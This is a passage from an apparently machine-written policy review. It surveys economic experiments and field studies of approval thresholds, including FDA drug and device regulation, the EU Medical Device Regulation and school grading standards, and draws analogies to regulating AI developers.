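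Both averages moved in the predicted direction, but investment also tended to decline as students gained experience. Once Feltovich and colleagues allow for this decline, the rise in the "benign" version is statistically significant, while the fall in the "worsening" version disappears. The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that easing an excessive standard helps than to the claim that easing a moderate one does harm. With only three sessions of ten students for each version, it could easily have missed a real effect.

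The computer may also have weakened the second test. As students invested, it rated the group higher and then had to promote fewer workers who failed. At the observed investment rate of 46%, investing raised a worker's chance of the better job by about 30 percentage points instead of the planned 20, so the quota reduced the incentive less than intended.

*Affirmative action and effort choice*, an experiment in high schools in disadvantaged parts of Queensland, offers some more support for the idea that people try harder when a standard is within reach. Pupils competed at a simple task, and the top third earned a higher rate of pay. When the experimenters gave the weakest third a head start that improved their chances of the higher rate, effort increased. But the pupils competed for a limited number of places, whereas a regulator can approve every developer that meets its threshold.

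### Groups that fall behind

In the classroom game in *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005), students play both employers and workers, so employers can develop prejudices of their own, which a computer in that role can't. Students are randomly assigned to be employers, "purple" workers or "green" workers, and employers start out knowing nothing about either colour. Low expectations of one colour can still become self-fulfilling, as in Coate and Loury's model. Fryer and colleagues present the game mainly as a teaching exercise.

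In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) studied the same problem with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, a worker decided whether to invest while a firm, which knew only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. If the worker invested and the firm hired, each earned 1,600 tokens (worth one cent each). If neither happened, each earned 1,200. A firm that hired a worker who hadn't invested earned only 400, so hiring made sense only if the firm thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that the worker had invested. Participants were paid for one randomly chosen round and took home $24.46 on average, including a show-up fee and a small payment for a gambling task.

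In the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers 600 tokens and green workers 200. Investing was never profitable for purple workers, and they did it only 5–14% of the time. After Dianat and colleagues cut the cost to 200 for everyone, purple workers invested 50–75% of the time, depending on the group of sessions, compared with 83–89% for green workers. The early disadvantage left a gap even after costs were equal, but not the complete collapse in investment that is possible in theory. Only 8 of the 67 purple workers never invested in the ten rounds after the cut.

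Next, the experimenters paid firms a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, and later withdrew it.

| Subsidy per purple worker hired | Purple workers investing: before / during / after | Firms hiring purple workers: before / during / after | Green workers investing: before / during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 50% / 65% / 48% | 52% / 70% / 42% | 86% / 76% / 80% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 58% / 69% / 59% | 54% / 86% / 52% | 89% / 78% / 83% |
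| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | 75% / 88% / 67% | 63% / 85% / 63% | 83% / 74% / 80% |

Every subsidy worked while it lasted, but the gains disappeared afterwards, even with the 900-token subsidy, which made hiring profitable whether or not the worker had invested. Dianat and colleagues say that the 20-round subsidy had somewhat longer-lived effects, because the remaining gaps between the colours were smaller or statistically unclear. That seems generous, since purple workers ended up investing less than before the subsidy and firms hired them no more often. The hiring gap shrank only because firms hired a smaller share of green workers, 71% compared with 83%.

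The subsidy changed firms' behaviour more than their beliefs. Dianat and colleagues asked firms in every round how likely the worker was to have invested. Firms were confident enough to hire a purple worker without the payment in only 42% and 47% of cases during the 10-round subsidies, compared with 67% during the 20-round subsidy. The screen also showed each colour's average since the first round, which always included the bad early results. A regulator that judged a developer on its whole history would be slow to change its mind for the same reason.

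A real regulator may learn even more slowly than the firms in this experiment, which found out after each round whether a worker had invested, even if they hadn't hired that worker. A regulator that refuses a system may never find out whether it was safe. *Experience-Based Discrimination*, in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, models employers who learn only by hiring. An employer that is too optimistic about a group hires more of its members and discovers the mistake, but one that is too pessimistic stops hiring them and so doesn't get the evidence that would correct its belief.

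Dianat and colleagues cite an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof in which competition between workers made discrimination emerge more easily and more strongly in Coate and Loury's setting. A full collapse in investment, though, may take more foresight than people have. In *Averting Economic Collapse and the Solipsism Bias*, Guarino, Huck and Jeitschko (2005) gave students a series of risky investments whose returns depended on how many others invested. In theory, even a student whose investments had all succeeded should eventually stop, knowing that less fortunate players would quit. The students mostly ignored what might be happening to others and kept investing as long as their own results were good.

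Purple workers invested more while firms had a reason to hire them. This seems to contradict the idea that easy approval weakens investment, but the effect of easy approval depends on the payoffs. In Dianat and colleagues' game, a worker who is sure to be hired earns 200 tokens more by investing. In Feltovich and colleagues' game, investing helps only by improving the test result, so a worker sure of the better job has no reason to invest. Ryoo's model differs from Coate and Loury's in the same way.

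### Researchers who choose what to test

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) let one player tamper with the evidence, which nobody could do in the hiring experiments. The game simplifies the model of the same name by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. A researcher wants an evaluator to accept a treatment that may work at two sites, with a 50% chance at each. The researcher secretly learns whether it works at one of them, then picks a site for the trial. The evaluator sees the result but not which site the researcher picked. If the evaluator accepts, the researcher earns 1 and the evaluator earns the share of sites where the treatment works, minus a fixed cost. Raising that cost amounts to setting a stricter approval threshold.

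The researcher's best plan is to run the trial at the known site if the treatment works there, and at the other site if it doesn't. Cotton (2017), in a talk on the experiment with the same title, describes the game as drawing one piece of evidence and then either reporting it or drawing a second and reporting that instead.

Of 100 such treatments, on average 25 work at both sites, 50 at one and 25 at neither. An honest trial at a random site succeeds for 50 of them, and those 50 work at 75% of sites on average. With selection, 75 trials succeed, but those treatments work at only 67% of sites on average. An evaluator whose cost of accepting is 0.7 should therefore accept a treatment after a successful honest trial but reject it after a successful selected one. An evaluator who overlooked the selection would accept all 75 treatments and lose a total of 2.5, instead of gaining 2.5 by accepting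 50 after honest trials.

Degan and colleagues found that researchers largely followed their best strategy, while evaluators departed significantly from theirs. In theory, the power to manipulate sometimes hurts researchers. For example, when the evaluator's cost is between 67% and 75%, a rational evaluator who knows about the selection rejects everything. In the experiment, researchers gained from manipulation at every cost level, which was possible in that range only if evaluators accepted treatments they should have rejected.

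Evaluators with low or medium costs, however, were better off when researchers could manipulate, because they could learn more from a failed trial. A researcher who knew of a site where the treatment worked would have used it, so a failure meant that the treatment worked at neither site. Evaluators with moderately high costs were worse off. A strict regulator therefore has more to lose from selected evidence than a lenient one.

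Manipulation was free in this game and researchers couldn't improve the treatment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stricter threshold leads developers to spend more on appearances and less on safety.

### From students to companies

Feltovich and colleagues argue that their results apply outside the laboratory because they are interested in changes in investment, not its level. If students over-invest by the same amount under every policy, the error cancels out when policies are compared. But in the "benign" version, over-investment fell from 35 points before the quota to 11 during it, so investment rose by only 6 points instead of the predicted 30. The certainty and Hawthorne effects would both make the error depend on the policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of a response than about its size.

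A company has more reason than a student to calculate carefully. The best-paid student in Feltovich and colleagues' experiment earned only A$15 more than the worst-paid, while a developer can assign a team to a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That should reduce random mistakes, but it might not remove the certainty effect, since lawyers and investors may also pay extra to be sure that a regulator won't block a launch. Professional reviewers know that applicants select evidence and would probably be harder to fool than students, but developers also have many more ways to select it.

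A more fundamental difference from the experiment is that AI developers deal with the regulator repeatedly. Dianat and colleagues matched players anonymously and at random, so a purple worker who invested could barely improve the group's average and could not earn a personal reputation. A frontier developer has its own record with the regulator, which can also question its staff, so an honest developer should find it easier to overcome distrust. But a developer could also use the relationship to learn which tests the regulator relies on and prepare for those.

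The hiring and sample-selection experiments also leave out the decision to apply. Workers were considered for the better job in every round and took either a free test or none, and researchers always ran one trial at no cost. Neither group could leave the market or pay for more evidence. In the models where applicants pay for their own tests, these choices make total evidence fall when the threshold gets too strict.

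## Field studies of drug and device approval

Companies that make drugs and medical devices face the decisions that the students acted out, except that they pay for their own tests and can drop a product if the regulator asks for too much. AI developers are in the same position, so these industries offer the closest real comparison for an approval threshold. Economists have observed what companies did when a regulator raised the threshold and, for medical devices, when it lowered the threshold.

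### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA only that it was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse. Congress changed the law after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, though the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old rules. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug did what they claimed. They also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency power over the design of clinical tests.

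Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. Projected forward, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. The United States also fell behind Britain, going from 13% more new drugs in 1960–61 to only about half as many in 1966–71.

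Peltzman looked in sales data for signs that the 25 drugs lost each year were all useless, in which case losing them would have done no harm. If advertising had misled doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they would have found out by using them, and demand for a typical new drug should have fallen faster before the law than after it. He concluded that patients lost far more from the missing effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This estimate leaves out safety, which he treated in a separate study, so it doesn't settle whether the law was worth having.

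The amendments may also have changed which drugs companies worked on. The typical market that an important new drug entered accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% after it. Hossain and colleagues' model would predict this shift towards larger markets.

### How much of the fall was due to the law?

Peltzman attributes every departure from his equation's predictions after 1962 to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that several other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have become more cautious even if the FDA had done nothing for two years. Safety science had also improved, and companies would have used some of the new and expensive tests without the law. The FDA's commissioner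 suggested that researchers had already found the easy drugs, and pointed out that new drug introductions were also falling in England, France and Germany.

The timing also complicates Peltzman's finding, because drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation accounts for that drop, but he fitted the equation to only 15 years of data.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate these explanations, because a shortage of good ideas would affect both countries, while the 1962 law applied only in the United States. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) report a comparison they made with Thomas. Research spending per new drug rose in both countries, but it rose more in the United States, and they estimate that regulation alone roughly doubled the American figure. The comparison probably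 understates the law's effect, because many of the same companies sold drugs in both countries, and a company that abandoned a drug because of the American rules would not have launched it in Britain either.

| United States | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| New drugs' share of all prescription drug sales | 20.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
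| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of companies with a new drug fell by more than half. By the end of the period the four largest companies had nearly half of new-drug sales, although their share of the whole market had hardly changed. Grabowski and Vernon think large multinationals coped better because they could afford the tests and could begin work in countries with easier rules. Fifteen large American companies ran nearly all their first tests in humans at home before 1966, but by 1974 they ran about half of them abroad. Companies had also begun to launch their American discoveries overseas. Of the 28 that reached Britain between 1972 and 1974, 18 either reached the United States later or had not reached it.

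It is less clear whether the industry as a whole spent more on evidence. The cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972, according to one estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite, and the industry's research budget grew severalfold. But much of that growth would have happened anyway. Suppose the law doubled the cost per drug, as the British comparison suggests, and cut the number of drugs to about two-fifths of what it would otherwise have been, as Peltzman claims. Total spending would then have been about a fifth lower than without the law. This calculation is rough, because it combines two methods and the cost of a drug includes research as well as tests. Still, the amendments may have produced more evidence about each drug but less evidence overall than there would have been without them.

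### Heart risks of diabetes drugs

The 1962 law required proof but set no numerical threshold. In 2008 the FDA set one for new diabetes drugs, after researchers linked rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug already on sale, to heart attacks. Makers had to rule out, with the usual statistical confidence, that a new drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 80% or more. If their data could not also rule out a 30% increase, they had to run a further trial after approval.

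The two limits look fairly close, but they differ greatly in cost. Suppose half the patients in a trial take a new drug that is in fact harmless. For a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of M, the trial needs to record about

42 / (ln M)²

heart attacks, strokes and deaths. That comes to 122 for a ratio of 1.8 and 611 for a ratio of 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, the company has to follow 6,100 patients for a year to meet the first limit and about 30,500 to meet the second. Evidence of rare harms becomes expensive quickly as the threshold tightens, and a safe drug gets no discount.

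The FDA let companies start selling a drug once it met the looser limit and collect the remaining evidence while it earned money. A company that doubted its drug therefore risked less than if the stricter limit had applied from the start. The trials also found benefits that the rule did not require companies to show. In 2015, one found that empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease. In 2020, the FDA proposed replacing the two limits with a minimum number of patients and years of treatment. The arithmetic shows the rule's cost to a company that kept developing diabetes drugs. Estimating how many projects the rule ended would require comparing diabetes with other diseases over the same years.

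### Do companies touch up their trial results?

If many companies whose results just missed the 5% significance threshold adjusted their analysis until the result passed, p-values would cluster just below 5%. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for such a cluster in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

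Adda and colleagues found no pile-up, although earlier studies had found one in the results that academic journals publish. Their conclusion required removing Colgate-Palmolive from the data, because the company had reported a p-value of exactly 5% for 137 of its 150 results. They thought this was a reporting mistake, and it would have created a large false spike on its own.

They then tested whether the number of results jumps at the line and stays higher, which would suggest that companies are keeping some failures out of the registry. The only statistically significant jump was in phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest, and only for the main outcomes, which decide whether the drug has succeeded. Phase III trials are the large, late ones on which the FDA mainly relies.

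Phase III trials look suspicious in another way, because 71% of companies' phase III results are significant, compared with 46% in phase II, the smaller trials that come before. For universities and public agencies, the share is 35% in both phases. An innocent explanation is what Adda and colleagues call selective continuation, in which companies are more likely to continue with drugs that did well in phase II. For example, a company might test 100 drugs in phase II, see 40 do well, and continue with 30 of those and 15 of the other 60. If every drug performs the same way again, 30 of the 45 phase III trials succeed, so the success rate rises from 40% to 67% without any cheating.

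To see how much of the real increase this explains, Adda and colleagues matched each phase II trial to later trials of the same drug for the same condition.

| Sponsor | Rise in share of significant results, phase II to III | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

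For the largest companies, the unexplained part is small enough to be due to chance. Smaller companies continue more often after weak results, probably because they have fewer other projects, yet their phase III trials succeed just as the larger companies' do.

The method assumes that a drug gets the same average score in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. A drug that works should score higher in a bigger trial, so trial size could account for some of the unexplained part. But large companies also run bigger phase III trials, and their unexplained part is close to zero. Together with the jump at the threshold, this is fair evidence that some smaller companies hide failures. They have more to gain from a single approval and less reputation to lose.

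The threshold stayed at 5% throughout, so the study can't show whether a stricter one would lead to more concealment. It does show that manipulation is not inevitable when billions of dollars depend on a known threshold. However, these companies faced a public registry and a regulator that could inspect their test plans, and each trial was expensive.

### Lowering the bar for medical devices

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies medical devices for which the FDA lowered the approval standard, which avoids confusing the effects of a stricter standard with those of a scandal. The agency sorts devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average, according to a survey of mostly young companies. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that it is equivalent to one already on sale,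 which costs $24 million and takes ten months. The maker of a Class I device generally has to register only its factory.

Rogers examines 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including some soft contact lenses, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compares them with similar devices whose class did not change, with devices for the same ailments, and with devices that the FDA moved later. Before the changes, the groups followed similar trends.

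| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically clear |
| New companies | 600% more in FDA submissions | 72% more in patent filings |
| Price of medical procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change overall | Hospitalisations 61–71% lower |

After the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least FDA experience, compared with 50% among the most experienced. The stricter Class III requirements had apparently kept out newcomers more than established companies, as stricter requirements did in the drug industry after 1962.

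New submissions rose to between 2.4 and more than 4 times their earlier number, and each cost about a third as much as before, so total spending on approval could have been anywhere from a quarter lower to a third higher. Companies produced less evidence per device but covered many more devices. Some of the early submissions were for products that already existed, such as devices with European approval, so not all of them required new research.

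The percentage increases start from small numbers. Before the change, a typical Class III device type attracted one submission a year and a company new to the FDA once in ten years. The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported 1,000% more new manufacturers and a 35% fall in prices after moves from Class III to Class II. Rogers now finds 600% more new manufacturers and no clear change in price. The FDA chose to reclassify devices that it considered relatively safe, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a randomly chosen device.

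### Why some devices became safer

The fall in injuries after moves to Class I is surprising, since these devices lost their safety review altogether. Rogers attributes it to their makers also losing a legal defence. In the 1990s, a company with FDA clearance could often use it to defeat a lawsuit from an injured patient. Without clearance, the company could be held liable for injuries, and so had more reason to prevent them. After the moves, the chance that a device type had at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled.

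Two further results support this account. Injuries fell most where large companies made the devices, and large companies have more to fear from the courts because a small company can escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. Rogers also found no change in safety when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after courts had stopped accepting clearance as a defence. If competition or new technology had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved again.

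The evidence is less reassuring for devices that moved from Class III to Class II, where the legal defence remained. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations, although other comparisons don't confirm it. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler described the injury results for this group in an earlier draft as mixed and noisy. With 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase in harm.

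Rogers also finds that older technologies do better after a move to a lower class. He estimates that the move increases harm for newer devices but reduces it for those on the market longer than about 30 years (Class III) or 63 years (Class II). By then, engineers know how a device fails and have written standards to prevent it. The ages are imprecise because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data, but it is plausible that testing before release is most useful when nobody yet knows what can go wrong.

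### Unclear rules and slow reviews

A company can also lose interest in approval because it doesn't know what the regulator wants, or because the regulator takes too long. People often blame a high approval threshold for both. The 1962 amendments combined all three problems, since they raised the standard of proof, left the FDA to decide what counted as "effective", and removed the deadline for a decision. Before the amendments, reviews took seven months on average.

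In the earlier invented example based on Coate and Loury's model, a higher threshold can increase investment in safety, but a vaguer rule or a longer queue never does. With a known threshold of 0.5, 80% of developers invest. If they think 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, only 67% invest, although the average is still 0.5. Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the share who invest by 3.2 times the variance. A queue reduces investment by making approval worth less. If waiting uses up a quarter of the value of approval, 60% invest at a known threshold of 0.5.

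Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found evidence that unclear rules slow approval. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, describes her study of 30 years of FDA data. The first device of each new kind spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the one that followed it. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first with a new kind of device.

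*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* takes up her distinction between not knowing how a product works and not knowing what to submit. The regulator controls only the second, and publishing guidance costs little compared with a clinical trial. The first company to seek approval helps work out what the guidance should be, and its competitors can then use it for free. Making approval much easier for followers may therefore weaken the incentive to go first. *Peltzman Revisited* describes a similar trade-off for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. After the United States eased their approval in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. The study finds that this discourages companies from developing new drugs, but that patients gained more from the competition than they lost.

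Some applicants prefer vague rules. *Navigating Medical Device Certification* draws on 22 interviews with device companies, consultants, reviewers and others involved in European approval. Several interviewees called the rules unclear or inconsistent, and a reviewer said that some companies discovered "too late" that their product counted as a medical device. But an investor saw the confusion as an advantage, because "you can build your own story that it's a class I device".

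### The European Medical Device Regulation

Europe changed its approval standard for medical devices, the wording of its rules and the number of reviewers at nearly the same time. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, replaced older and looser directives. It requires stronger clinical evidence, moves many existing products into higher risk classes, and makes companies keep collecting safety data after a product goes on sale. Organisations called notified bodies review the riskier devices, and fewer of them qualified under the new rules than under the old ones. Companies also had to get new certificates for devices already on sale, which increased demand for reviews while there were fewer notified bodies to do them.

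Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, cite the industry's own surveys, which put the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months. To prevent shortages, the EU has repeatedly postponed the deadline for older devices to get a new certificate. It is now the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The European Commission's evaluation found the process too complex and costly, and the rules inconsistent from one country to another.

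Manufacturers say in surveys that they have moved first launches away from Europe, and that they have withdrawn some low-margin products because a new certificate would cost more than the product earns. Previously, companies often launched in Europe first because it was easier. Europe had no compulsory public register of certified devices until 2026, so nobody yet knows how many devices it has lost, and most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in looser rules.

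Azamatov and colleagues also compare sales growth across the market. Sales of implants, which need the most evidence, are growing by 4–8% a year, while sales of digital health products and wearables, which need little or none, are growing by 15–20%. They warn against blaming regulation for the gap, because the implant market is older and larger and might be growing slowly anyway. They conclude, more cautiously, that heavy evidence requirements determine which companies can take part, and that smaller companies are the most likely to drop out.

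Without a comparison group, the European data can't show how much of the damage came from the stricter standard and how much from the queue. A new rule may help separate the two, because it limits review times without changing the evidence standard. From February 2027, a notified body will have 30 days to check an application and sign a contract, 120 for audits of the company's quality system, 90 to assess the technical file and 20 to decide. These add up to 260 days, less than half the current median, although the rule allows a limited number of interruptions. If companies come back once reviews are faster, the queue was a large part of the problem, and if they don't, the standard is a more likely cause. From 2028, notified bodies will also have to publish their median times and costs, which will replace the industry's figures with independent ones.

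But a deadline doesn't increase the number of reviewers, so notified bodies could meet it by turning applicants away or by reading their files less carefully. Less careful reading would lower the effective standard without changing the written one.

### How far AI differs from drugs and devices

A company can sell the same hip implant for ten years, so a 20-month review delays its income but leaves most of it intact. An AI model can be out of date before such a review ends, and its developer may change it several times during that period. Slow reviews would therefore harm AI developers more than device makers, and the regulator would have to decide which changes require a new review. Estimates of how drug companies responded to a higher standard do not account for these problems.

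Drug trials also stay valid for longer than AI tests. A drug that lowered blood pressure in 1990 still does so today, because the compound and the human body have not changed. AI tests lose value when developers train new models on the test questions, or when users find ways around a safeguard that held during testing. Stern's results suggest that regulators should give clear guidance, which helps honest developers know what to prepare. But if the guidance reveals the exact test, any developer can train a model to pass it. A regulator could publish the required level of safety and the scoring method but keep the questions secret.

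Several of the findings also depend on harm reaching the people who use the product. Peltzman judged drugs by whether doctors kept prescribing them, which makes sense if doctors can see that their patients are not improving. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers can remain popular with its other customers, so a regulator could not detect that danger from its sales.

Rogers's result about lawsuits has the same limit. The injured patients he studied knew which device had hurt them and could sue its maker, and the makers that improved most were those with enough money to pay. Liability may partly substitute for an approval rule when an AI product gives its customers bad medical or legal advice, because that situation is similar. A victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would find it much harder to prove that a particular model had contributed. The damages could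 also exceed what any developer could pay, which would put even the richest companies in the same position as Rogers's small device makers.

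## Field studies of schools, licensing and workplaces

Schools hold thousands of pupils to the same standard, and economists can follow each pupil's test scores to see who works harder when the standard rises and who gives up. Researchers cannot study drugs or devices this way, because companies develop too few of any one kind to compare those just short of a new threshold with those far below it.

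### Who responds to a higher pass mark

Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, models a pass-or-fail school diploma. Employers look only at the diploma, so a pupil gains nothing by learning more than it requires. Each pupil has a highest standard they are willing to work for. A pupil whose limit is 70 points learns 60 points' worth if the standard is 60 and 70 if it is 70, but does no work if it is 71.

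Raising the standard by one point adds a point of learning for every pupil who still meets it, but pupils who give up lose most of what they would have learned. Suppose 80 pupils meet a standard of 60, and a pupil who gives up still learns 20 points' worth, a loss of 40. Raising the standard to 61 then increases total learning by 39 points if one pupil gives up (79 − 40) but reduces it by 2 if two do (78 − 80).

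Betts and Costrell (2000), in *Incentives and Equity Under Standards-Based Reform*, predict which pupils will change their behaviour when the pass mark rises. Suppose 10% of pupils fail at the old pass mark, and 20% would fail at the new one if everybody worked as before. Pupils near the 20th percentile can still pass with a little more effort, so many of them work harder. Those just above the 10th percentile were only just passing and the diploma was barely worth the work to them, so many now do less or drop out. Pupils at the very bottom would have failed anyway and the best pupils pass easily, so neither group has a reason to change.

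A stricter pass mark can also change people's earnings without changing their skills. Betts (1998), in *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings*, shows that both the most and the least able can gain. Suppose ten pupils have skills from 1 to 10, and employers pay graduates the average skill of graduates and everyone else the average skill of non-graduates. With a pass mark of 6, graduates earn 8 and the others earn 3. With a pass mark of 8, graduates earn 9 and the others earn 4, because the pupils with skills of 6 and 7 now raise the average among non-graduates. Only those two pupils earn less than before. This effect should matter less for AI, because customers of frontier developers know each company by name and can try its models.

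### Strict and lenient grading

Betts and Grogger (2003), in *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement, Educational Attainment, and Entry-Level Earnings*, used a survey that followed about 15,000 pupils from 1,000 American high schools, starting in 1980. They counted a school as strict if its pupils did better on a national maths test than pupils with the same grades elsewhere. Pupils at schools that were stricter by one standard deviation (a measure of how much schools typically differ) scored about 0.8 points higher in final-year maths. That is small compared with the differences among pupils, but the average pupil gained only 2 points over the last two years of school.

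Strong pupils gained the most. Scores rose by 0.85 points at the 75th percentile, and by 0.34 points at both the median and the 25th percentile. A model with a single pass mark would not predict this, because strong pupils pass anyway. But letter grades create several thresholds, and a pupil far above the pass mark may be close to an A.

Strictness had no clear effect on graduation overall, but it lowered graduation rates among Black and Hispanic pupils, even though average scores rose in both groups. Betts and Grogger suggest that weaker pupils saw their classmates improving faster and became discouraged. Many pupils who dropped out also missed the final test, and Betts and Grogger assumed that these pupils had kept their earlier rank. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the pupils who gave up. Among those who did not go to college, the same increase in strictness was associated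 with earnings about 1.4% higher in their mid-twenties, a result of borderline statistical significance.

Schools that grade strictly may also teach better, which makes the effect of strict grading hard to isolate. Figlio and Lucas (2004), in *High Grading Standards Improve Student Performance*, reduced this problem by following the same children as they moved between tough and easy teachers in the primary schools of Alachua County, Florida. They used a state test to judge how generously each teacher graded and a separate national test to measure learning. Children made over half a year of extra progress in reading and maths when they moved from an easy teacher to a tough one. Teachers' grades did not depend on the national test, so the children had apparently learned more, not just become better at pleasing their teacher.

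The benefit depended on how a child compared with their classmates. The table shows the extra progress from raising a teacher's toughness by one standard deviation.

| Child | In a weak class | In a strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat below average | 0.07 years | Nearly 0.33 years |
| Far above average (reading) | 0.71 years | 0.18 years |

Figlio and Lucas explain the effect of tough grading by whether a student's grade was in doubt. An excellent reader in a weak class gets an A from an easy teacher without trying, but has to work for one from a tough teacher. A weak child in a strong class has to work to avoid a poor grade. This is good evidence that people respond most when the outcome is uncertain.

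Very few children seem to have given up. The estimated effect was negative for fewer than 1% of them, and none of those negative estimates was statistically significant. But young children can't leave school, and their parents may step in to help. In a survey of parents with two children in these classes, Figlio and Lucas found that when one child's teacher was tougher than three-quarters of teachers and the other's was tougher than only a quarter, parents spent about 60% more time on homework with the child who had the tougher teacher. A developer's investors might similarly put more money into safety work if approval were in doubt.

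Low standards could instead lead parents to invest less. In the model in *Educational Standards and Parental Investment*, parents have less reason to spend money on a child's education when the child will work to reach a minimum standard. Some children then perform worse than they would with no standard. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist's safety floor likewise gives the base developer less reason to invest in safety.

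Some of the apparent benefit of tough grading may come from tough graders being better teachers in other ways. Figlio and Lucas argue against this, noting that parents rated tough teachers lower than easy ones. However, *Easy A's, Less Pay*, a 2026 study of high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland, finds that teachers who inflate grades are also moderately worse at raising test scores.

More recent work on older pupils also supports tough grading. Gershenson, an economist at American University, studied algebra classes in North Carolina and found that pupils missed slightly fewer days under tougher graders. LA School Report describes gains in all 20 of his team's categories of pupils, with slightly larger gains for stronger pupils.

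### When a whole state eased its grades

North Carolina's public high schools moved to a more lenient grading scale in 2014, according to Penn GSE's *Brooks Bowden highlights consequences of lenient grading in "The Economist"* (2024). Because the standard changed for everyone at once, differences between teachers are less of a concern. Alegria (2024) reports that the minimum mark for an A fell from 93 to 90. The new scale led to fewer failing grades.

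Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten found in *The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency* that a more lenient grading scale raised grades but not achievement. To separate the effect of the new scale from other differences between pupils, they compared pupils born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date, who were nearly the same age but entered high school a year apart. Attendance fell only among weaker pupils, while grades rose only among stronger ones. By the end of high school, the gap between the two groups on the ACT, a college entrance exam, had widened.

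Betts and Costrell's theory can explain why weaker pupils missed more school. A pupil who had been working just hard enough to pass could now pass with less work. The theory also predicts that an easier pass mark will keep some pupils from giving up, and Penn GSE mentions a slight rise in graduation rates.

*Easy A's, Less Pay* comes closest to separating these two effects, because it measures two kinds of leniency. Pupils whose teachers give higher grades across the board later score lower on tests and are less likely to graduate, while pupils whose teachers are reluctant to fail anyone are more likely to graduate. Lowering the pass mark therefore keeps more pupils in school, but lowering the marks needed for good grades weakens the effort of those who would have stayed anyway. The Hechinger Report notes that the study has not been peer reviewed.

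Easier grading may similarly have raised college graduation rates. In *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) find that graduation rates rose along with grades, even though students' preparation and time in paid work should have made them less likely to graduate. They attribute much of the rise to grade inflation. A rising graduation rate is therefore weak evidence that students learned more, just as a regulator's rising approval rate would be weak evidence that AI systems had become safer.

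### Exams and courses required for graduation

An exam that pupils must pass to graduate is more like an approval threshold than a teacher's grades are. Pupils either pass or fail, and in the external exams that *Educational Reform and Disadvantaged Students* describes, they must meet a fixed standard rather than compete with their classmates.

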